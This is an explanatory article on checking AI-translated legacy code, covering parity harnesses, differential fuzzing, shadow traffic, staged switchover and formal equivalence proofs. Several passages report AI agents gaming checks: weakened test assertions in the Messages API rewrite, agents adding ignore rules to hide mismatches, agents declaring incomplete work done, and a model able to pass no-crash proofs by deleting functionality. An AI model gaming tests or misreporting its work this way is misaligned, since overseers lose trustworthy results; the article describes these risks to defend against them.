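```cobol
IF CUST-AGE > 65 AND REGION NOT = "07"
    COMPUTE PREMIUM = PREMIUM * 0.92
END-IF
```

A language model can easily restate this as "customers over 65 get 8% off, except in region 07", but it can't tell from the code why region 07 is different. The reason may have been a state law, or a contract that ended in 1994. If nobody remembers, the safe choice is to keep the exception and record that its purpose is unknown.

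A model can also misread a rule, particularly if another part of the program changes the premium later. The rule should therefore be used to predict what the old program will do. In this case, a 66-year-old outside region 07 should get the discount, while a 65-year-old outside the region and customers of either age inside it should not. Running the old program on those four customers takes seconds, and if a prediction is wrong, the model has missed something. Turner's plugin similarly extracts testable rules. It also cites the source code for each and waits for a person to approve its plan before writing the new program.

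Feng points out that much of what people know about PostgreSQL is missing from its code and tests, and survives only in old emails, notes on past changes and the memories of veteran developers. He suggests having AI read the mailing lists and turn past failures into tests before those developers retire. A company could do the same with its support tickets and incident reports.

### A Fortran simulator without tests

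Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published in September 2026, describes a system of this kind. The French AI company helped a European energy operator move a 40,000-line simulator of an underground reservoir from Fortran 77 to C++. The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

Fortran 77 makes such a program hard to follow. Its functions share data through COMMON blocks, areas of memory that any part of the program can change. Names have at most six characters. A misspelled name can silently create a new variable, whereas a C++ compiler would report an error.

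Mistral illustrates this with a calculation of gas density, which contains the line:

```fortran
RHOG(IC) = ROG(IV) + DROG(IV)*(P(IC)-PTAB(IV))
```

The program has a table of densities at certain pressures. For other pressures, it takes the density from one row and adds that row's slope times the difference in pressure. `IC` is the number of the cell in the simulated reservoir, and `IV` is the row of the table. In the published example, the Fortran loop uses the same row for every cell, while the C++ version looks up a row for each pressure. Suppose the row for 100 bar has a density of 80 and a slope of 0.8, and the row for 110 bar has 88.5 and 0.9. For a cell at 112 bar, the first row gives 80 + 0.8 × 12 = 89.6, and the second gives 88.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 90.3. Mistral simplified the code for its article, so the real simulator may not contain this difference. But both versions look reasonable,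 and only running them would show that they can disagree.

Mistral's team therefore built what it calls a parity harness before any agent translated code. The team added routines to the Fortran program that save its state at chosen points, and built a test framework that loads the saved values into the C++ version. The harness checked the final results and the intermediate values that the customer's reservoir engineers had picked as most important. In the gas example, the Fortran program saved a density of 42.71834, and the C++ function had to reproduce it.

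Mistral describes the goal as numerical equality. Because computers round after each step, anyone building such a harness has to decide how close counts as equal. A common rule limits the difference to a small fraction of the old value:

$$|x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}| \le \varepsilon\,|x_{\text{old}}|$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the density may differ by about 0.00004. A result of 42.71836 passes and 42.71934 fails. The rule also needs a fixed minimum tolerance, because otherwise an old value of exactly 0 would allow no difference.

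A simulation repeats its calculations thousands of times, so a tolerance that looks strict for one step can be loose for the whole run. An error of one in a million at each step, always in the same direction, grows to about 1% after 10,000 steps. It helps to check intermediate values by starting each module from the Fortran program's saved state. This keeps earlier errors out of the test, so a failed check shows which module is wrong. The owner should set the tolerances with someone who knows the physics before seeing the results, because it is tempting to loosen a limit until the last test passes.

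The team also needed to know what the code was for. A parser built a tree of function calls, and more than a hundred agents documented the functions, starting with those that call no others. The agents could consult the old PDFs. A reviewing agent checked each description and asked for corrections.

The translation took three attempts. In the first, one agent per function worked alone for a week. The result ran, but Mistral's engineers thought it looked like Fortran written in C++. The COMMON blocks had become global variables, and the old jumps from line to line were still there. For the second attempt, they gave each module a planner, a coder, a tester and a quality reviewer. The code improved, but the agents got stuck on difficult bugs with nobody to help. In the third, a person ran the coder, tester and reviewer one module at a time and stepped in when they stalled.

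A harness like this makes long agent runs safer, but it checks only whether the two programs agree, so it could not reject the first version for being hard to maintain. It also covers only the reservoirs and operating conditions that somebody chose to simulate. Mistral sells this service, so its account is probably favourable, but building the harness first is sound advice for any numerical program.

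### COBOL in banks and government

The largest systems of this kind are in banks and government agencies. Public information about them consists mostly of plans and company announcements, with few test results.

Morgan Stanley has concentrated on recovering the rules from its old code. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the bank's own tool, DevGen.AI, had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English specifications since January, saving its developers an estimated 280,000 hours. Developers then write the new code from these specifications. Having a person do this step is a sensible precaution, but a developer who works only from a specification will repeat its mistakes, and the hours saved don't measure how often the specifications were wrong.

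In March 2025, WIRED reported a much bolder plan for the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to about 70 million people. According to the report, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, was assembling a team to move the agency's systems off COBOL within months, probably using generative AI. The agency had counted more than 60 million lines of COBOL about a decade earlier, and its own 2017 modernisation plan had allowed around five years.

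Translating that much code in months no longer looks impossible. The agency has over 100 times as much code as Bun, but agents translated Bun in 11 days and can work in parallel. Testing the translation is harder. In the COBOL-Coder results, some translations compiled but failed their tests, even though the programs were far smaller than a benefits system. A rounding mistake can also make a payment wrong without causing an error message.

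Unlike an owner with no records, the agency knows what it has paid, so it could run a new program on past months and compare every payment with the original. An error affecting one person in a thousand would still mean 70,000 wrong payments. The people affected would tend to have unusual histories, such as a widow with earnings in two countries or someone whose claim began under an old law. A sample of typical claims would include very few of these people, so testers would have to select such cases deliberately.

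## Comparing both programs on the same inputs, then switching over

A test suite has expected answers only for inputs that somebody chose in advance. Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and uses the old program's output as the expected answer. A machine can therefore make millions of comparisons, using generated inputs or copies of real users' requests.

Comparing outputs does not depend on how the code is arranged. Having an agent read the old and new code and list anything missing can be unreliable when the code has been restructured, as an experiment in assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* shows. The experimenters took finished rewrites of code from Oakridge, a working TypeScript product, removed one check from each, and gave them to agents to verify. When the code had only moved to new files, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. On a 2,782-line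 rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74, and agents that missed it often declared the work complete. On a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule, they restored it in all 11 sessions. The agents may be comparing the two versions line by line and losing track where the lines no longer correspond, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

### From a difference to its cause

Suppose a company has rewritten its invoice service. For the same order, the two versions return:

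```
old: {"invoice": 7, "total": 118.20, "created": "09:14:02", "tags": ["new", "eu"]}
new: {"total": 118.2, "invoice": 7, "created": "09:14:05", "tags": ["eu", "new"]}
```

A byte-by-byte comparison would report a mismatch for nearly every order, including this one, making real errors hard to find. Testers therefore normalise the outputs first by removing differences that don't matter. They can sort the fields, because their sequence has no meaning in this format, and ignore the creation times, which differ only because the new program ran three seconds later. The tags are harder to judge, because customers will notice the change if a web page shows tags in the order it receives them. Even the missing zero matters to a customer whose software reads the total as text.

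Every normalisation rule leaves something unchecked. For example, if the comparison ignores the creation time, it won't reveal whether the new program uses the wrong time zone. Giving both programs the same fixed clock and the same random numbers is better because it removes the cause of the difference. If that isn't possible, the comparison can at least check that the two times have the same format and are within a few seconds of each other.

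One mistake can cause thousands of mismatches, so the next step is to group them. A script can label each mismatch with the field and the kind of difference, such as "total: number in the old version, text in the new", and count how often each label occurs. Programmers or agents start with the most common label, find the cause and fix it. They then have to rerun the comparison, because one error often hides another. For example, if the new program rejects a request, nobody can see yet that it would also have calculated the wrong total.

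How strict the comparison should be depends on what users do with the output. Different compressed files can unpack to the same original, so a compression program can have many correct outputs for one input. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes an AI translation of the compression program Zopfli from C to Rust that gave identical output on every input its author tried. An earlier research system, Syzygy, had produced a version whose output was correct but not identical to the original program's. Most users would be happy with either. But if a company recognises files by a checksum, a short code calculated from their bytes, Syzygy's version would make newly compressed files look different.

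Requiring identical output also makes errors easier to find. If the only rule is that files must unpack correctly, a translation that barely compresses them will pass. But the new program then has to match all the small choices in the old one. The Zopfli translation also kept the C version's functions and their arguments at every step, and its author admits that the result doesn't look much like ordinary Rust.

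### Generated inputs and 30 million GIFs

*Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers combined AI translation with differential fuzzing. Google has since used this combination on software it runs for its users. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* (September 2026) concerns giflib, a widely used C library for GIF images. Such libraries process files from untrusted sources, so an attacker can exploit a memory error in one to break into a system.

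The fullest account of the checking is a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, had the company's Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the names that other C programs use to call the library. They had to correct some of the Rust by hand, mainly where it handled memory ownership and lifetimes or exchanged data with C code.

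The engineers then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and required the images to match the C version's bit for bit. Few real files are damaged or malicious, so they also fuzzed the library for six days, making 200 million attempts.

Purely random bytes would have been poor inputs. A GIF file starts with the letters G, I and F, and only about one random file in 17 million does. Of 200 million random files, a decoder could reject all but about 12 after reading three bytes. Fuzzers usually start from valid files and make small changes to them. Many also record which parts of the program run. If a changed file reaches code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

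The fuzzing found two faults, both in the old C code. The library mishandled a rare case when unpacking LZW, the compression method that GIF files use. It could also write outside the allocated memory, a fault introduced by an earlier patch to giflib. According to NVD's *CVE 2026 26740*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, the memory error lets a remote attacker cause a denial of service, usually by crashing the program. Google had already replaced the C library in its own systems by the time outside researchers reported the error publicly.

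何 also reports that the Rust version runs about as fast as the C version, and that Google removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding. This shortened the longest delays but took away a second line of defence, so Google now depends more on the translation being right. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) stresses that such translations still need human oversight.

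Giflib was a favourable case because it is small, its decoder always turns the same file into the same image, and Google had millions of real files to try. Jonkers (2026), in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, describes the project as a test of whether AI-assisted rewrites are feasible. Google also pays Jonkers's foundation €40,000 a year to help it maintain Rust replacements for other C libraries.

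Testers can accidentally leave out the code most likely to fail. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with mathematical proofs, avoided this when it rewrote a small piece of the Linux kernel in Rust. The C code counts the items in its input, reserves enough memory for that number, and then reads the items in. A known security hole, CVE-2024-53104, let the code read in more items than it had counted and overflow the memory. The company kept the counting step in its tests and fed each fuzzed input to both versions. Giving both versions a generous block of memory would have been simpler, but it would have made the overflow impossible.

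Fuzzing also misses bugs in programs that engineers have fuzzed for years. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, a system based on a language model, found 45, with only a 25% overlap. In a separate experiment, the overlap was about 60%. In both cases, many bugs were found by only one tool. These were security holes, not translation errors, but Groß's advice to use both methods seems sensible for a rewrite too.

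### Ladybird's byte-for-byte rule

Ladybird is a web browser that its developers are writing from scratch. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling, the project's founder, translated the compiler in the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The compiler splits a script into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

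Two correct compilers can produce different bytecode. To add two numbers, for example, one might put them in temporary slots 1 and 2, and the other in slots 4 and 5. But Kling required the Rust version to build the same tree as the original and produce identical bytecode, byte for byte.

This rule makes normalisation unnecessary, and it can reveal errors that running the script would not. For example, if the Rust compiler left out an instruction that matters only for negative numbers, a web page that used only positive numbers would still look right, but comparing the bytecode would reveal the missing instruction.

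The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Kling estimates it would have taken him several months by hand. He decided what to port and in what order, and guided two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of short prompts. He also had different models review the code, a step that Bun's project did not include, but he doesn't report what they found.

The two compilers gave the same results on all 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test collection, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling then browsed the web with both compilers running and checked that they produced identical output for every script. In a note with the same title (2026), Simon Willison argues that this kind of work by agents is much less risky when there is a trusted old version to compare with.

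To meet the rule, the Rust code has to copy how the C++ compiler assigns temporary slots, and Kling says it reads like translated C++. He plans to simplify it once his team is ready to retire the old compiler. After that, byte-for-byte comparison with the C++ version will be possible only if somebody keeps a copy of it running.

### Live traffic and Anthropic's Messages API

An online service is harder to compare than a compiler. The same script should always compile to the same bytecode, but a service's answer to the same request may depend on the time, on stored data and on other services. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes such a case. An API is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Customers' software and Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, use the Messages API to send requests to Claude.

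Traffic grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Anthropic wanted to move the service from Python to Rust because Rust would use far less processor time per request. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in about a week. Checking and correcting it took from April to September. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the rewrite eventually cut processor time per request by about 70%.

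Anthropic points out that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. In a live service, checking can be harder than finding a solution, because customers rely on quirks the test suite doesn't cover and nobody has a complete definition of correct behaviour.

*Same reply, different turn* (2026), a blog post that draws on Anthropic's account, gives the position in April. The Rust version passed about 98% of its tests, but on real traffic it matched the Python version for only about a quarter of the inputs compared. The two figures are compatible. A test usually checks one feature, while a comparison can fail because of any difference anywhere in a response. If a response had 20 parts and each part matched independently 93% of the time, the whole response would match only 23% of the time:

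$$0.93^{20} \approx 0.23$$

One common mistake could have the same effect. A field missing from three-quarters of all responses might fail only a handful of tests.

The tests were also less strict than they looked. An audit found more than 100 weakened assertions. In a Python test, the change might look like this:

```python
assert reply == saved_reply      # before
assert reply.status == 200       # after
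```

A status code of 200 means only that the service handled the request without an error, so the weakened test would pass even if Claude's answer were empty. An agent told to make every test pass can raise the pass rate by changing either the program or the test.

The simplest protection is CodeMeepo's rule that agents may not change the tests. If agents have to edit some tests, a script can list every changed assertion for a person or a separate agent to review. The rules for comparing live traffic need the same protection, because an agent told to reduce mismatches could reach zero by adding rules to ignore the fields that differ.

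### Replaying Claude's answers

Claude can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If the Python and Rust versions had each called Claude separately, Claude's replies would have differed even if the Rust code was perfect. Anthropic therefore ran the model once for each request and replayed its output to the Rust version. This also avoided paying for a second model run, which would have cost far more than running the code being tested.

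This is a form of shadow traffic, in which copies of real requests go to the new system while the old one still serves users. Typically, the old version answers the customer, and a recorder saves whatever that version receives from other services. The new version then gets a copy of the customer's request and uses the recording instead of calling those services. A script compares the two responses, and the new version's response is used only for this comparison.

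Replaying recorded answers can hide errors in the requests the new version makes. Suppose the Rust version dropped the last paragraph of a customer's question. The recording would still contain Claude's answer to the full question, so the two responses would match. To catch this, the script also has to compare what each version would have sent to the model.

Recordings can also hide interruptions. *Same reply, different turn* tests this by cutting off the end of an invented reply, in which Claude asks for a weather forecast, and sending it to a client program twice. The client accepted the shortened reply and ran the forecast function when the stated length matched it, but reported an error and did not run the function when the stated length was that of the full reply. A replay tool that measures the recording and states that length will therefore make a broken connection look successful.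 Tests of the new version need deliberate interruptions and delays as well as recorded answers.

Other services pose a further problem because their requests change things. A shadow copy of a payroll system must not pay anyone, or employees will receive their wages twice. Testers can replace its connection to the bank with a substitute that only records the payments the new version would have made, then compare these with the payments the old version made.

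Live requests also contain private information, so engineers shouldn't look for bugs by reading customers' conversations. The comparison can run automatically and report only the name of the field, the kind of difference and the number of cases. An engineer might learn that 40,000 responses lack the field recording why Claude stopped writing, without seeing any of their text. The engineer can then try to reproduce the fault using a made-up request with the same structure. At Anthropic, teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. According to TechRepublic, the months of checking also involved human review.

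### What a clean comparison proves

Suppose the two versions finally agree on every one of $n$ requests, picked at random from real traffic. They may still disagree on requests outside the sample. Let $p$ be the share of all requests on which they disagree. If the requests are independent, the probability of finding no mismatch in the sample is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

Statisticians often look for the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

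$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This value is the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample of that size would turn up less than 5% of the time. For a service with 100 million requests a day, the bound works out as follows:

| Clean requests | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Mismatches a day at that rate |
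|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

So after a million requests without a mismatch, there could still be up to 300 mismatches a day. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one a day would take three full days of traffic without a mismatch.

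The count has to start again when somebody changes the new program, because the earlier comparisons tested different code. Only fresh requests give a fair estimate. Programmers have used the saved requests to find and fix bugs, so the new version is bound to do well on them, and rerunning them shouldn't add to the count even if they all match.

If Google's 30 million GIFs were a random sample of the files its systems receive, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be one in 10 million files. The 200 million fuzzing runs don't give such a bound, because a fuzzer's files are not a sample of what users send. The runs are useful because they test code that ordinary files rarely reach.

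Even when the overall mismatch rate is low, the new version could fail on every request from one customer. In the example with a million clean requests, the 300 possible mismatches could all come from a hospital that sends 300 requests a day. Random sampling can also miss rare features. If one request in 10 million uses a certain feature, a random sample of a million requests has about a 90% chance of not including it.

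Real requests aren't fully independent either. If one company's software sends 200,000 nearly identical requests, testers learn little more from them than from a few. One remedy is to sample each feature separately. With 30,000 clean requests for a feature, the bound for that feature is one in 10,000, however rarely customers use it. Testers may have to wait months or write artificial requests to get that many.

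The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. A comparison of payroll runs from April to September would include no year-end tax statements. Customers update their own software and may start to use an old feature in a new way. So it makes sense to keep comparing the two versions after the sample shows no differences, and to replay recorded inputs from unusual periods through both if the owner has kept them.

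### Switching over in stages

Shadow traffic can't show how customers will react to the new version's answers, because no customer receives them. A difference the comparison was set to ignore as harmless, such as the order of two tags, may still break somebody's software. Owners therefore usually switch in stages. They might send 1% of traffic to the new version, then 10%, then half, pausing after each step to check for errors, delays and complaints.

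Suppose a fault affects one request in 1,000, and the service receives 100 million requests a day. Switching all requests to the new program at once would cause 100,000 failures on the first day. Switching 1% of them would cause 1,000, which is still enough to notice. A fault that affects one request in 10 million would cause only about one failure in ten days at the 1% stage, so the early stages mainly protect against common faults.

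Moving 1% of customers is usually better than moving 1% of requests. If requests are split at random between the two versions, a customer might get one answer from the old version and the next from the new one, and any difference would look like an unpredictable fault. The first group should also include a mixture of customers, because a group made up only of the company's own staff, or only of small customers, may not include anyone who uses the difficult features.

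The old version should stay ready throughout, so that the owner can switch back within minutes. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust compiler the default for all users in February but kept the C++ compiler in the browser. One setting switches back to C++, and another runs both compilers and checks that their output is identical. A developer who suspects that the new compiler caused a problem on a web page can therefore compare the two compilers on that page.

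Switching back is harder if the program stores data. Suppose the new version of a payroll system saves dates in a format that the old version cannot read. Switching back after a week would make that week's records unusable. The new version should keep writing data in a form the old one can read until nobody expects to switch back. The owner should also test switching back at least once before it is needed, because an old system that has been idle for months may not start properly.

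After the switch, owners can reverse the shadow arrangement, so that the new version serves users while the old one receives copies of the same inputs. This continues the comparison at full scale and keeps the old version in working order, but owners have to pay to run both. Work that took 1,000 processors in Anthropic's Python version would take about 1,300 with both versions running, so the company would save nothing until it switched the old one off. For a payroll system, it might be sensible to run both for at least a full year, so that the comparison includes the annual tax forms.

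### When the old program keeps changing

Developers usually keep fixing bugs and adding features to the old program during the months of checking, and each change has to reach the new version too. An owner can forbid changes to the old program during the rewrite, as software teams have often done, but few businesses could accept that from April to September. An 11-day translation like Bun's makes a short freeze more realistic, although the repairs afterwards take longer.

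Another approach is to make every change in both versions. If a change is made only to the old version, continuous comparison will soon show a new group of mismatches, unless no request in the sample uses the changed feature. Developers therefore also need a list of changes to carry over. When agents do the translation, they can work through that list each day.

Replacing the program piece by piece avoids most of the duplication, because each finished piece exists only in the new language and developers make later changes there. GitHub did this in the Copilot runtime port that Toub describes. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took about 14.5 weeks, during which GitHub kept shipping releases. The Rust parts and the remaining TypeScript parts called each other through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs use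 compiled code.

GitHub's developers made the change in 128 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, for a total of about 800,000 lines of Rust. Nobody can read that much code closely in one sitting, so GitHub must have relied heavily on its automated tests. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft's developers also moved a working service in this period, changing Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while it was live.

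The long checking period also limits how much time faster translation can save. Anthropic spent about one week writing the first version of the core code and roughly 25 weeks checking and correcting it. If Claude had written that first version instantly, the project would have finished only about 4% sooner. Better comparison tools, or a model that made fewer mistakes, would have saved much more time.

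Ladybird's developers expect to use both C++ and Rust for years. Kling says most work on the engine will continue in C++, and porting to Rust will be a long-running side project. The core team will decide which parts to port and in what order, and he has asked volunteers to talk to the team before they start so they don't spend time on code the team can't accept.

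## Proving that old and new code agree

Even after 300 million matching responses, two programs may differ on an input that no user has sent. A proof can rule this out because it covers every input. But it depends on assumptions, and until recently experts needed years to write one for a sizeable program.

### One bad input in four billion

The absolute value of a number is the number without its minus sign. Suppose a company has a Java function that calculates it for signed 32-bit numbers, and an agent translates the function into Rust:

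```java
static int abs(int x) {
    return x < 0 ? -x : x;
}
```

```rust
fn abs(x: i32) -> i32 {
    x.saturating_abs()
}
```

These numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart. Given that number, Java wraps around and returns −2,147,483,648 again, while `saturating_abs` returns the largest number available, 2,147,483,647. The two functions agree on the other 4,294,967,295 inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of including the bad one:

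$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{32}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00023$$

In *Syzygy*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024) used a million random strings to check their Rust translation of the C program Zopfli. These tests ran over 95% of the lines in the original, but a test can run a line without trying the value that makes it fail.

A careful tester would try the smallest number anyway, and a computer could test all four billion inputs in seconds. Neither approach would help find a bug that appears only when one of a function's two 64-bit inputs is exactly 17 times the other.

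A solver finds such inputs by calculation. It is a program that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Here there is one condition:

$$\text{old}(x) \neq \text{new}(x)$$

The solver treats x as 32 unknown bits and works out what each function does to them. It returns −2,147,483,648 almost at once. If the agent then replaces `saturating_abs` with `wrapping_abs`, which wraps around as Java does, the solver reports that no x satisfies the condition, which proves that the functions agree on every input.

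### Symbolic execution

A symbolic execution tool takes both programs and a list of the outputs to compare, and automatically produces the conditions for the solver. It runs each program with a symbol, such as x, in place of a number. At every `if`, it follows both branches and records what must be true of x on each. The Java function has two paths. It returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The solver then checks whether any path through the old program can give a different result from the matching path through the new one.

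The guarantee covers every input that takes one of the explored paths, but there are often too many paths to explore. If a program adds up the absolute values in a list of 30 numbers, each number may be negative or not, so there are $2^{30}$ paths, or about a billion. Tools can merge some paths, but a long loop with a few branches soon uses up the available time or memory.

The small kernel programs that Dasu and colleagues translated into Rust suit this method because Linux only loads programs that are certain to finish within a limited number of steps. The researchers compared the compiled versions of each program, using a solver to check whether the return values, the stored data or the messages sent to users could differ. For 109 of the 115 programs, the solver proved that they could not, except on runs that hit one of the declared failures. For three others, it proved this for only some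 of the functions, and the last three were too large for it to finish. A mistake by the language model that wrote the Rust would not undermine these proofs, because the solver would reject a bad translation.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents and turns the whole program into one large formula for a solver. VERT, the translation system from 2024, uses one to check a language model's Rust code against a reference version, also in Rust. To produce the reference, it compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and converts the result into Rust by fixed rules. The reference would be hard to maintain, but it only has to give the right answers. VERT runs random tests on both versions and then uses the model checker to search for an input on which they differ.

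Kim and colleagues ran VERT with loops limited to 14 rounds. For the program that adds up absolute values, a clean result at this setting would prove that the two versions agree on lists of up to 14 numbers. The check would not reveal an error that appears only on longer lists, such as a new version with room for only 16 numbers. Bun's undersized table had a similar flaw, which appeared only when the table held more than 270,000 filenames.

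Raising the limit makes the formula bigger, especially when loops are nested. With three nested loops, 14 rounds of each require $14^3 = 2{,}744$ copies of the innermost code. But if a loop can never run more than 14 times, the result is equivalent to a full proof.

### Translation validation

Compiler developers have long faced a similar problem. A compiler rewrites a program many times to make it faster, and any rewrite could change what the program does. One answer is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. The developers of CompCert did this for a realistic C compiler in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts their proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

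An easier approach is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998. The compiler may contain bugs, but after each run a separate tool tries to prove that the program behaves the same before and after the change. The guarantee applies only to that program, so the tool must repeat the work for the next one. Most validators also depend on information about the kinds of change the compiler makes, and some check loops only up to a fixed number of iterations.

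Each AI translation must be checked individually, because a language model follows no fixed procedure that anyone could prove correct in advance. The model may also restructure the code in ways that no validator is designed to handle, so Kim and colleagues have AI agents search for a proof for each translation.

### Full proofs and what they cost

A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, is a program in which a person or an AI writes a proof in small steps. A checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians use the same tools to check AI proofs of theorems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) points out that without a checker, a model's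 claim that two programs agree is only as reliable as the model's own reasoning.

Proof assistants can also handle loops of any length. The person or agent writing the proof finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. For the program that adds up absolute values, the invariant could be "both versions have reached the same place in the list and have the same total". This is true at the beginning, when both totals are 0. If it is true before a pass, both versions add the same amount, so it is still true afterwards. The totals therefore match at the end of a list of any length.

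Kim and colleagues' system takes a C program, its Rust translation, the name of the function to check and any restrictions on the inputs. An agent first matches the C and Rust arguments. Ordinary software then compiles both programs, writes the theorem that they agree, and fills in the parts of the proof that are the same for every program. A second agent has to prove the rest. It cannot change the theorem, and the system rejects any proof that adds assumptions. If the agent decides that the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the programs differ, and the system runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

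The researchers also ran VERT and RustAssure, a tool based on symbolic execution, on the same 519 translations:

| Tool | Found that the versions agree | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' system | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT had two minutes for random tests and two for model checking, while the new system took 23 minutes per program on average. But more time would not remove VERT's false alarms. Besides the 65 caused by invalid inputs, 32 occurred because VERT required identical results where C allows any result, and 23 were caused by changes VERT made to the programs before checking them, such as storing fractions with less precision.

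The new system also raises false alarms. Only 3 of the 26 differences it found were translation errors. The other 23 involved undefined behaviour, mostly arithmetic overflow, where the Rust version behaved differently from the compiled original. An owner who treats the compiled program as the standard, as the TRACTOR testers do, may still want to know about those 23.

Half the checks cost $1.09 or less and took up to 13 minutes. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, cost $44 and took more than five and a half hours. On seven hard programs, the model with the lowest price per token cost $41 on average and failed to finish one, while the model with the next-lowest price cost $27 on average and finished all seven.

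Programs of about 13 lines are much smaller than those in a real migration. Kim and colleagues also tried QOI, a 312-line image format library, and proved both its reading and writing functions correct in a total of 19.6 hours. At that rate, a program as long as Bun would take almost four years of agent time. Agents can work in parallel, but larger programs also use threads, networks and libraries that the system does not yet support. File handling is difficult too, because the proof matches the two programs' file operations one by one. It would fail if the Rust version correctly read in one operation what the C version read in several.

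A project by Theorem, a formal verification company, suggests that size alone may not be the obstacle. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each translation matches the original. AI models completed 97% of the statements on their own. Theorem's staff solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed more than two and a half years. However, Rocq and Lean have exact mathematical definitions, while C and Rust programs are much messier.

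### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far proves something different. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports proofs that Anthropic and Theorem produced about 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes machine-generated input to the library.

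*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turns a harness into a theorem. Software compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a fairly simple type of processor, and adds checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes. It then combines the program with a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove, which is that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude writes the proof and Rocq checks it.

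If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the patched version instead. Claude could easily cheat by removing functionality, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The developers therefore penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log for auditing.

The work produced proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some of these bugs appeared only on inputs of tens of megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

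For comparison, the best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a very small kernel. Lim and colleagues report that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof. Claude's typical proof is three times as long as seL4's, and people did not have to write it. But seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while most of Claude's show only that a program does not crash. An absolute-value function that returned 0 for every input would pass a no-crash proof despite being useless. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) acknowledges that errors in a program's logic rarely cause the kind of failure that automatic tools detect.

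Some of the harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. The proof then covers that check too. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

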